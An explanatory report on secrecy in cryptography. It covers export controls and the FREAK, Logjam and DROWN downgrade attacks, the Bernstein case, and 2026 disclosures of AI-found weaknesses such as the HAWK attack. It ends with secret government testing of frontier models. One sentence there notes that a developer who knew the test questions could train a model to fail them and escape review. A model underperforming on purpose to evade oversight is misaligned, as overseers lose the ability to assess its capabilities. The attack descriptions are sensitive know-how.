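These figures probably overstate the overall effect of secrecy orders in peacetime. During the war the Patent Office made about one application in 25 secret, compared with roughly one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Wartime orders also had no expiry date, unlike those under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. But a particular inventor can still wait a long time, and two wartime applications on cryptography did not become patents until 2000.

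### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

By the early 1980s, officials also wanted to restrict other kinds of university research. In 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The panel recommended limiting the use of research contracts to control scientific information.

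Wallerstein's account of the cryptography dispute appeared as an appendix to the panel's report. He doubted that the voluntary review system would transfer easily to other fields, where the government would find it much harder to judge the effect of a single paper. A biology agency, for example, would face thousands of papers and might have nobody able to assess them as well as the NSA could assess a cipher.

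The White House took a similar position in its 1985 directive on federally funded research. Its preference for classification over looser controls gave university researchers some protection against the kind of vague warnings Hellman had received. But the directive left existing laws in force, including those on secrecy orders and exports. It also did not address knowledge that a company had agreed to keep secret, and IBM said nothing about differential cryptanalysis for another nine years.

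## Export controls on encryption and the weak keys they left behind

Under the review system of 1981, American cryptographers could publish a paper even if the NSA objected. But US law treated most encryption products as munitions, so it restricted sending foreigners programs that used the same protective methods anyone could read about in a library. To comply, companies built a deliberately weak encryption mode into software used worldwide. The government dropped most of the rules in 2000, but the weak mode was still putting users at risk in 2015.

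### What companies could export

Until late 1996, exporters of encryption needed a licence from the State Department. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, who support strong encryption, explain in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) that the department usually refused if the key was longer than 40 bits. It was more lenient with products for banks. Anyone could send an encrypted message abroad, but sending the software to encrypt or read one required a licence.

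Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions of their products for foreign customers, with weak encryption or none. Many other companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to everyone, so the export controls also left Americans with poorer protection.

A 40-bit key gives very little protection today. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, used $400 graphics cards that could each test 515 million keys a second. At that rate, one card can try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes, but would need more than four years to try every 56-bit key. Computers were much slower in the 1990s, but the NSA had a great many. Kehl and colleagues quote the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote that the exported products could keep out casual intruders but not the government.

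The rules also treated the same text differently depending on how it was stored. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a textbook on cryptography and a floppy disk of the programs printed in it. The State Department said he could export the book but would need a licence for the disk. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation because foreigners had obtained copies, although people had uploaded the program only to American sites.

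The Clinton administration offered to relax the limits if companies adopted "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a copy of each key for the police and intelligence agencies. Few customers wanted this, and the government eventually dropped the condition.

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Usually keys of up to 40 bits |
| From late 1996 | Up to 56 bits, if the company planned for key recovery |
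| From September 1998 | Up to 56 bits, with no such plan |
| From January 2000 | Any length, to almost any buyer except a foreign government |

The 1996 change also moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Restrictions on exports to sanctioned countries remained after 2000. In June 2026, the department used its export powers to make the company Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

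### How browsers acquired a weak mode

In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape designed a protocol called SSL, a set of rules that lets a browser and a website encrypt what they send each other. Its successor, TLS, protects most web traffic today. SSL had to work even if an American bank's website had strong encryption and a customer in France had only the weaker export version of the browser.

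The solution was to let the two programs negotiate. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the methods it can use and the server picks one. The designers included "export" methods in the list, so that a strong program could agree to use weak encryption with a weak one. They weakened three things:

- RSA keys, which the server uses to receive a secret from the browser, had at most 512 bits.
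- The prime numbers in Diffie–Hellman, another way to agree on a secret, also had at most 512 bits.
- The key that encrypts the messages themselves had only 40 secret bits. In the early version SSLv2, the browser simply sent the rest of the key unencrypted.

When it became legal to export strong encryption, nobody removed the weak mode from the protocol, because some software still depended on it, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack*. This seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested the weak mode, and two programs that both supported strong encryption should always have used it.

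### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that lets someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website force the connection to use a weak RSA key. The browser requests ordinary RSA, but the attacker changes the request to export RSA, and the server replies with a signed 512-bit key. Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome had a bug that made them accept this key instead of rejecting it as one they hadn't requested.

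The browser then uses the weak key to encrypt the secret that will protect the rest of the connection. To read that secret, the interceptor has to factor the 512-bit key, which took about seven hours of rented computer time and cost about $100. Servers often kept the same weak key for days, so an interceptor could break it once and use it against many visitors. In a final check, SSL and TLS require each side to confirm which messages it sent and received, but an interceptor who knows the secret can forge the confirmation.

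Logjam, announced two months later, did the same to Diffie–Hellman. The server chooses a prime *p*, a number *g* and a secret number *b*, and sends *p*, *g* and gᵇ mod *p* (the remainder when gᵇ is divided by *p*). The browser picks its own secret *a* and returns gᵃ mod *p*. Both can now calculate

gᵃᵇ mod *p*

and use it as their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is extremely hard if *p* is large enough.

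The export version used the same steps with a 512-bit prime. The server signed the numbers it sent, but the signature did not cover the choice between export and ordinary mode. An interceptor could so request the export version from the server and present the small prime to the browser as an ordinary one. Browser makers had followed the protocol correctly here, so the flaw was in its design.

In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the attack fast enough to use. Most of the work of finding the secret exponent *b* depends only on the prime, and 92 per cent of the popular sites that accepted the export version used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

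### DROWN

DROWN, announced in March 2016, works even if the browser never falls back to weaker encryption. The interceptor records about 1,000 modern connections and then attacks them through any server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, such as an old mail server the website's owner has forgotten.

The interceptor takes an encrypted secret from one of the recordings, alters it slightly, and sends it to the old server as if starting an SSLv2 connection. The server decrypts it and immediately sends a reply encrypted with the result. In export mode only 40 bits of that result are secret, so the interceptor can find them by trying every possibility. Each success reveals a little more about the original secret. After about 40,000 such connections and the computing needed to search for a thousand 40-bit keys, the interceptor can read one of the recorded connections. Aviram and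 colleagues did this in under eight hours for $440.

They also found a faster version that took about a minute on one processor by exploiting bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One bug let a user send part of the key unencrypted even with a strong encryption method, a feature the designers had meant only for export. Users could not protect themselves by updating their browsers, because the weakness was entirely on the servers.

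### How many servers were affected

The table shows the share of HTTPS servers (web servers that use SSL or TLS) that were vulnerable to each attack when researchers announced it. "Trusted" servers have a certificate that browsers accept as proof of identity. The FREAK figures come from daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015).

| Attack | All HTTPS servers | Trusted servers | Top million sites |
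|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | not given | 3.4% or 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The Logjam paper gives both figures for trusted servers, in different places. The FREAK figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an attack also required the visitor's browser to have the bug. In the days after the announcement, 18 per cent of page loads on the researchers' test page came from such browsers. But those visitors were not typical, and many people had already installed the fix.

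The NSA's public website was among those vulnerable to FREAK. Princeton CITP points out that the site held no secrets, but that the agency's efforts to weaken exported encryption had made its own site less secure.

Website owners fixed FREAK quickly. The share of trusted servers accepting weak RSA keys fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent in a week, and to 1.8 per cent after a year. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) suggests this was because most of the affected sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many customers, so a few companies could repair a large number of sites. Owners fixed DROWN more slowly, and 28 per cent of all HTTPS servers were still vulnerable almost four weeks after the announcement, down from 33 per cent.

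There seems to be no public record of criminals using any of the three attacks. The researchers helped by warning the makers of the main software before publishing. But someone intercepting traffic who had found one of the attacks earlier might have left no trace, so the harm before 2015 is unknown.

### How much of this was the law's fault

Kehl and colleagues call FREAK and Logjam a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. David Adrian, who worked on all the server scans, argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before Netscape designed SSL 3.0 in 1996. Both are right that without an export grade, attackers would have had no weak mode to exploit.

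But the law had not required anyone to keep the weak mode after January 2000. Programmers left it in, and website owners left it switched on, because they thought it was safer to support every old method than to turn away a customer with an old browser. SSLv2 also had serious flaws unrelated to export rules. In 1996 two cryptographers wrote that their attacks on it would stop mattering once servers stopped accepting it, but 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still accepted it in 2016.

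The law probably deserves most of the blame for creating the hazard, and the software industry for letting it last so long. Designers let programs negotiate between strong and weak encryption, so even the strong programs contained the weak methods, which could remain for as long as the protocol was in use. Separate weak products would have disappeared as customers replaced them.

### Bernstein and the right to publish source code

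Export controls also restricted what researchers could publish. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wrote a paper about it, two programs in source code (the form of a program that people write and read), and instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it replied that he would need a licence for all of them, and he sued.

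Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling two to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the government's argument that source code was different because it could make a computer do something, writing that a program's practical use did not remove its protection as speech.

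The rules were therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts seldom allow. They gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Rejected applicants could not go to court.

The decision matters for safety because sharing source code is one of the best ways to find mistakes in a cipher. As Fletcher explained, other cryptographers can turn the code into a working program and test it. If a cryptographer may show the code only to Americans, fewer people look for flaws.

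On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift most of the controls, and two weeks later the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because new rules in January 2000 freed most published source code from the controls. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining controls. According to a statement on his website, cr.yp.to, a government lawyer told the court in 2002 that officials did not want an email whenever researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case in 2003. She found that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown a sufficient injury to sue over (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

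Bernstein is therefore a weak precedent, though the case is famous. Peter Junger, a law professor who brought a similar lawsuit in Ohio, pointed out in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that the leading decision on whether programs are protected speech came from his own case.

It is hard to tell how much research the controls prevented. Cryptographers could still publish papers, and printed source code was generally exempt. The activist John Gilmore thought the controls had their main effect through uncertainty, because people who had a right to export something feared they did not. Fletcher cited evidence of self-censorship, but her main example was companies that avoided criticising the licensing system for fear of hurting their applications. Their silence matters to anyone trying to improve the rules, but it does not show that researchers withheld knowledge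 of a flaw or a better cipher.

### Controls on intrusion software

A later export control affected people who report security flaws. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added rules on "intrusion software". Such software gets around a device's protections to take data or change how the device works. The member countries wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

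The controls restricted the systems used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and technical information for developing it. They left out the software itself, mainly so that people could still analyse viruses. The restriction on technical information caused the trouble, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to show its maker how an attacker could exploit it. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as exporting technical information for developing intrusion software.

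Published information was exempt, so a researcher needed no licence to post the flaw on the internet, where any attacker could read it, but might need one to warn the maker privately first. This gave researchers a perverse incentive to skip the private warning. Coordinated disclosure depends on such warnings, and it is how the DNA screening flaw and the three attacks on TLS reached the people who could fix them.

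Several people reported that the rules had deterred them. In 2015 a British student, Grant Willcox, left some of his exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) out of his published dissertation and gave the Wassenaar rules as one reason. The same year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where it had paid researchers for flaws and passed them to the manufacturers. The organiser said the company had found Japan's version of the rules too complicated.

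These are only a few cases, and Willcox also had to consider his university's ethics rules. But the complaints persuaded governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department shelved it and American diplomats sought to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed that the limits on technical information would not apply to reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to sharing information in response to a cyberattack.

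European countries had applied the original wording since the end of 2014, so researchers there worked under it for about three years. The exemptions cover information but not every tool, so a company that sells software for testing a customer's defences may still need a licence. The exemptions show that a government can write an export control that lets people warn each other once it understands how they do it. The diplomats who wrote the 2013 text were thinking about spyware companies, and few security researchers saw it before governments agreed to it.

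### The government's case for weak exports

American officials had a serious reason for the encryption controls. In a statement that Fletcher quoted, a State Department official said that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets, including armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers, deny the United States vital information. Officials knew that strong encryption would eventually spread and hoped to delay it.

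Critics replied that determined enemies could already get strong encryption elsewhere. A George Washington University study found in June 1999 that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products, on average about as good as American ones. This argument is strong for a foreign army or a well-organised terrorist group, but weaker for everyone else, because most people use whatever comes with their computer. A smuggler or a minor official who bought ordinary American software in 1995 probably got encryption that the NSA could break, and may never have thought to replace it.

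In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, wrote that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security" and would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute had little way to detect an impact on security, since the NSA does not publish the messages it reads. The cost figure was a forecast, and the government lifted the controls before anyone could test it. The NSA and the Commerce Department had themselves reported in 1996 that some companies expected their foreign sales to rise greatly, in some cases more than tenfold, if they could export stronger encryption.

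There is some indirect evidence that weak keys are valuable to intelligence agencies. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked NSA documents are consistent with the agency having broken a common 1,024-bit form of Diffie–Hellman to read private network traffic. But the export rules had not imposed that key length. Measuring how much the controls helped the NSA would require knowing which messages it read in the 1990s only because the key was short, and whether the senders would otherwise have used a longer one. The NSA may have records of the first, but perhaps nobody can determine the second.

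The controls were easiest to defend in the early 1990s, when few civilians needed encryption and American companies dominated the software market. By 1999 people were shopping and banking online, and foreign competitors offered strong products, so the controls exposed more people to criminals while probably producing less intelligence. From 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption to most of the same foreign customers, but the weak mode continued to cause damage long afterward.

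## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption that experts had considered sound, unlike export-grade keys, which everyone knew were weak. The companies that owned the models had to decide whom to tell. In July Anthropic published nearly everything about an attack that used one such weakness. By December the company was helping the US government warn the public about another weakness without naming the affected method.

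All three disclosures that year bear on the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is already under way. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary machine, could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Nobody has built one, but governments want people to switch beforehand to methods that should withstand it. NIST has standardised ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the shortest step between two points is extremely hard.

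| | HAWK (July) | Lattice papers (November) | Cryptography in use (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public could not read | The attack | The papers | The attack, the name of the algorithm and the dates of discovery |
| Who needed it | HAWK's designers and NIST | Future users of the new standards | Owners of the affected systems |
| For how long | One to two months | Unknown | Months, and still secret in early December |
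| What followed | The designers withdrew HAWK | The standards stayed the same | Faster migration, conflicting advice and guesswork |

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that a message or program comes from its apparent sender. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a NIST contest for more signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

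HAWK's private key is a hidden transformation between two lattices. According to The Hacker News, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an extra symmetry of a certain kind would let an attacker search a lattice of about half the dimension. They did not think at the time that this affected HAWK. Mythos found such a symmetry. Searching a lattice takes exponentially more work as its dimension grows, so the discovery greatly reduced the estimated work needed for an attack.

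| Version | Estimated work before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

Anthropic's program should break HAWK-256, a version that exists only for researchers to attack, in under four hours on a 96-core server. The two versions meant for real use remained far too hard to break, but restoring their old safety margin would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

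Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and some companies. On 28 July it posted the attack to NIST's public forum and released working code for HAWK-256. The next day the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

This openness carried little risk because no product used HAWK. Secrecy could have done harm, since NIST might have standardised a scheme much weaker than it believed. The earlier proof by van Gent and Pulles was also already published, so anyone else with a capable model could have started from it.

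On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The attack does not threaten the full cipher. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking of such results to become the bottleneck, and secrecy makes this worse because fewer people can help.

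Anthropic also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It suggested that universities, governments and industry work out an answer together. Instead, a few companies and the US government worked one out in private.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, including a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the panel found the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. In its initial assessment,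 the panel also said it expected the attack to improve and advised people to continue moving to the new standards.

Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences yet, but wrote that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Many security experts thought the announcement had caused needless alarm. Anyone worried by the news could check the announcement against the verdict of the panel, whose members had studied the papers and did not work for Anthropic.

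Some experts found the result reassuring. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, reasoned in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the AI companies were evidently attacking the new standards and that this was the best result they had found. His reasoning is sound only if companies publish their most damaging results, and two days later it became clear that they sometimes do not.

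### A warning without a name

On 2 December the NSA told operators of American classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that "frontier SI [superintelligence] companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the call to move faster. Nobody named an affected algorithm, and at first it was unclear whether the agencies meant only the lattice papers.

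The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but separate from Anthropic's research and concerned with other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

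On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found them. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published its researcher's instructions to the model, including the typing errors.

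The companies' migration of their own systems had been several years away, but they moved it up to the first half of 2027. Other organisations had to choose among several timetables. The NSA wanted its operators to speed up immediately, while the NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. NIST promised a faster timetable but did not yet give dates.

Advice about which algorithms to distrust was also inconsistent. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince later told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Those guidelines recommend larger RSA keys as a temporary substitute. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Rob Joyce,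 a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Joyce called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

### What people guessed from the guidance

Most of the guesses concern elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites, messaging services and cryptocurrencies use. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A user chooses a secret number *d*, adds a standard point *G* to itself *d* times, and publishes the result, *dG*. An attacker who could work out *d* from *dG* could forge the user's signature. For a well-chosen curve with N-bit numbers, the best attack in print takes about

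2^(N/2) steps,

which makes 2¹²⁸ for the popular 256-bit curve P-256. Cryptographers call this 128 bits of security.

In its technical guidance, the NSA listed algorithms for operators to look for, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Within hours, Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He pointed out that the NSA did not list RSA as a concern and allowed even 2,048-bit RSA keys where older equipment required them. By the usual estimates, P-256 is stronger than those keys.

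Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, offers two possible explanations. The NSA may tolerate weaker RSA keys only because some old equipment supports nothing better, and may know of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384. Or P-256 may now be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett, a security developer, leans towards the second because Google has since decided that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, but will continue to trust their 2,048-bit RSA keys.

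The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so its absence is weak evidence of a new attack. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) collects his objection along with evidence for an attack. This evidence includes a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that it gives less protection than they had believed.

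By 5 December the rumours included a formula. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, had heard speculation that a new attack takes only

2^(N/3) steps.

For P-256 that would be about 2⁸⁵, or some 7 trillion times less work than before. Cook, a mathematical consultant, guesses that the energy for one attack might cost around $100 million, with a rough range of $10 million to $1 billion. By the same formula, P-384 would still have 128 bits of security, which would explain why the NSA continues to accept it. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of this.

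### Why partial warnings leak

A useful warning has to identify what to replace first, which also shows attackers which algorithm is probably weak. The only way to hide this completely would be to treat every old algorithm alike, but owners would then waste time replacing sound algorithms while the weak one stayed in use. In the 1970s, American officials gave French weapon designers useful guidance just by saying which designs would fail. In this case, readers drew similar conclusions from which keys the NSA would accept.

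The leak may help attackers more than owners. A foreign intelligence service has to decide where to use its computing time, and a credible hint that an attack on elliptic curves exists could justify a far larger search than the one that broke HAWK. Owners need to know how much computation the attack takes, as well as whether it exists.

Garrett gives the example of the security chip that many computers use to store a key proving the machine's identity. Most of these chips that are more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and RSA signatures are much slower on them. An owner could instead keep a stronger key on an ordinary disk, but a thief could copy it more easily. Garrett thinks that extracting a key from a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. The owner should switch to the disk only if breaking P-256 costs less than that, and Garrett has no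 way to find out whether it does.

The guesses could also be wrong, in which case people are hurrying to replace sound keys and may be neglecting the weak ones. Attackers would be misled too, but would lose only some computing time.

### The case for withholding the attack

The makers of DNA screening software had a first repair within weeks, but a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm can't be patched, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. The NSA warns that replacement may be difficult or impossible when a device checks its software with keys built into its hardware. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration.

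Recorded messages are an even better argument for secrecy. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Switching to a new algorithm protects future messages but not the copies adversaries already have. If the method stays secret for another three years, those messages will be three years older by the time anyone can read them, and many will have lost their value.

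How long secrecy helps depends on how soon someone else finds the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third discovery may not take long. A small group of mathematicians at GCHQ discovered RSA only about four years before public researchers did. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) expects a Chinese model to find the same result within months or a year, and argues that lasting secrets in mathematics are no longer possible.

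Even a few months of secrecy could help if people use them to upgrade. Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that most people will receive it through automatic updates. A handful of large companies could therefore protect much of the rest quickly. Secrecy helps a factory or hospital much less if its equipment will take ten years to replace, because the attack will probably be public long before then.

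### The case for telling owners more

Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that companies put into fixing how computers stored dates before the year 2000. Hasty changes to a network can cause the kind of outage that an attacker would want. The price of bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell sharply after the announcement, so some people have already lost money.

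Academic cryptographers could help judge the danger, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Other experts cannot look for a more efficient version of the attack, or test whether it also affects the algorithms that the NSA recommends as temporary substitutes. Officials can ask a few trusted people to do this, but the HAWK attack shows the limits of relying on a small group, because it combined one team's published proof with another team's search.

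The government could have named the affected algorithms and given the rough cost of an attack while keeping the method secret. The American biosecurity board proposed something similar for the bird flu papers, and it would be easier here because owners do not need the method to replace a key. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers little they have not already read if the guesses about P-256 are right. It would tell them more if the guesses are wrong, but it would also keep many owners from replacing the wrong keys.

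Officials may have a good reason not to name the algorithms. A capable AI model might be able to rediscover the attack once someone points it at the right algorithm, which would make publishing the name nearly as dangerous as publishing the method. But in that case, the NSA should also have avoided publishing guidance from which an expert could guess the name in an afternoon. On the public evidence, naming the algorithms plainly would have been better.

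### Who decides whether to reveal a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it secret for spying. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence, military and civilian agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to people who use the affected product. The NSA provides the secretariat. If the officials decide to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the product's maker, who can then repair it.

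Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The usual remedy is poorly suited to such attacks because no single company can repair an elliptic curve. The NSA's announcement did not mention the process, so outsiders do not know whether any civilian agency had a formal say in what to withhold.

The process is also meant for flaws that the government can keep secret. In this case two companies knew too, so officials needed their cooperation. The companies may have had more influence over the result than any civilian agency, but they had reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

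Some people suspect that the NSA knew of the weakness long before the companies did. Wang notes that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, brought back RSA, and advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait. He infers that it already had an attack on 256-bit curves. This is speculation, and it conflicts with Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new, though the NCSC might not know everything the NSA knows. The NSA has kept a similar secret before, when it and IBM said nothing about differential cryptanalysis for many years. If it did so again, millions of users adopted a weak curve in the meantime and missed a decade in which they could have replaced it without rushing.

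### The request to stop looking

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

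Two people told Reuters that all three had. According to Geo News' reprint of the Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), they said that Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. OpenAI's chief research officer had warned staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see important results first, and limit how far customers could use AI to attack encryption. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be legally binding.

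Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions because encryption is a "huge national security issue". A pause has one clear advantage over secrecy, because nobody can steal an attack that has not yet been developed. It would work best if American companies were far ahead of others. But by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

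The proposed clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to help. AI companies employ experts from around the world, and some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Under the voluntary review of 1981, authors could keep working while they waited for the NSA's reply.

Three of the companies best equipped to test cryptographic algorithms have reportedly paused that work. The pause matters most for P-384 and larger RSA keys, which most need further testing because people are now adopting them in a hurry. The NSA has told system owners to use one of these until they can switch to post-quantum cryptography.

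## Testing of frontier AI models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 while testing models they had not yet released. Such tests also show whether a model could help people attack computers or build weapons, and whether users can get past its safeguards. The US government and outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the companies, also test some models. In 2026 the government refused to publish the rules for its testing, and the companies bargained with evaluators over what they could make public.

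### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on early access to AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The company and officials choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

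The tests themselves should stay secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so escape review, and an attacker could learn which skills officials fear most. But these reasons do not apply to the rest of the arrangement, such as what a company has to hand over, who examines it and how they protect it.

Officials wrote those rules into a separate framework, which they finished around 1 August. The order had not classified the framework, and many observers expected to read it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, staff went through the document with selected companies, which could not scan or photograph it and have had to rely partly on memory.

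The public's information comes from people who heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which their developers do not release for others to download and run. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.

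Some of these precautions would be useful to any company with a dangerous model, but many developers with less advanced systems will probably never see them. A developer outside the process also cannot easily tell whether its next model will fall under the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), their main complaint is that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else works without seeing the framework.

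### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government relied on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that the executive branch now chooses which products companies can release, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

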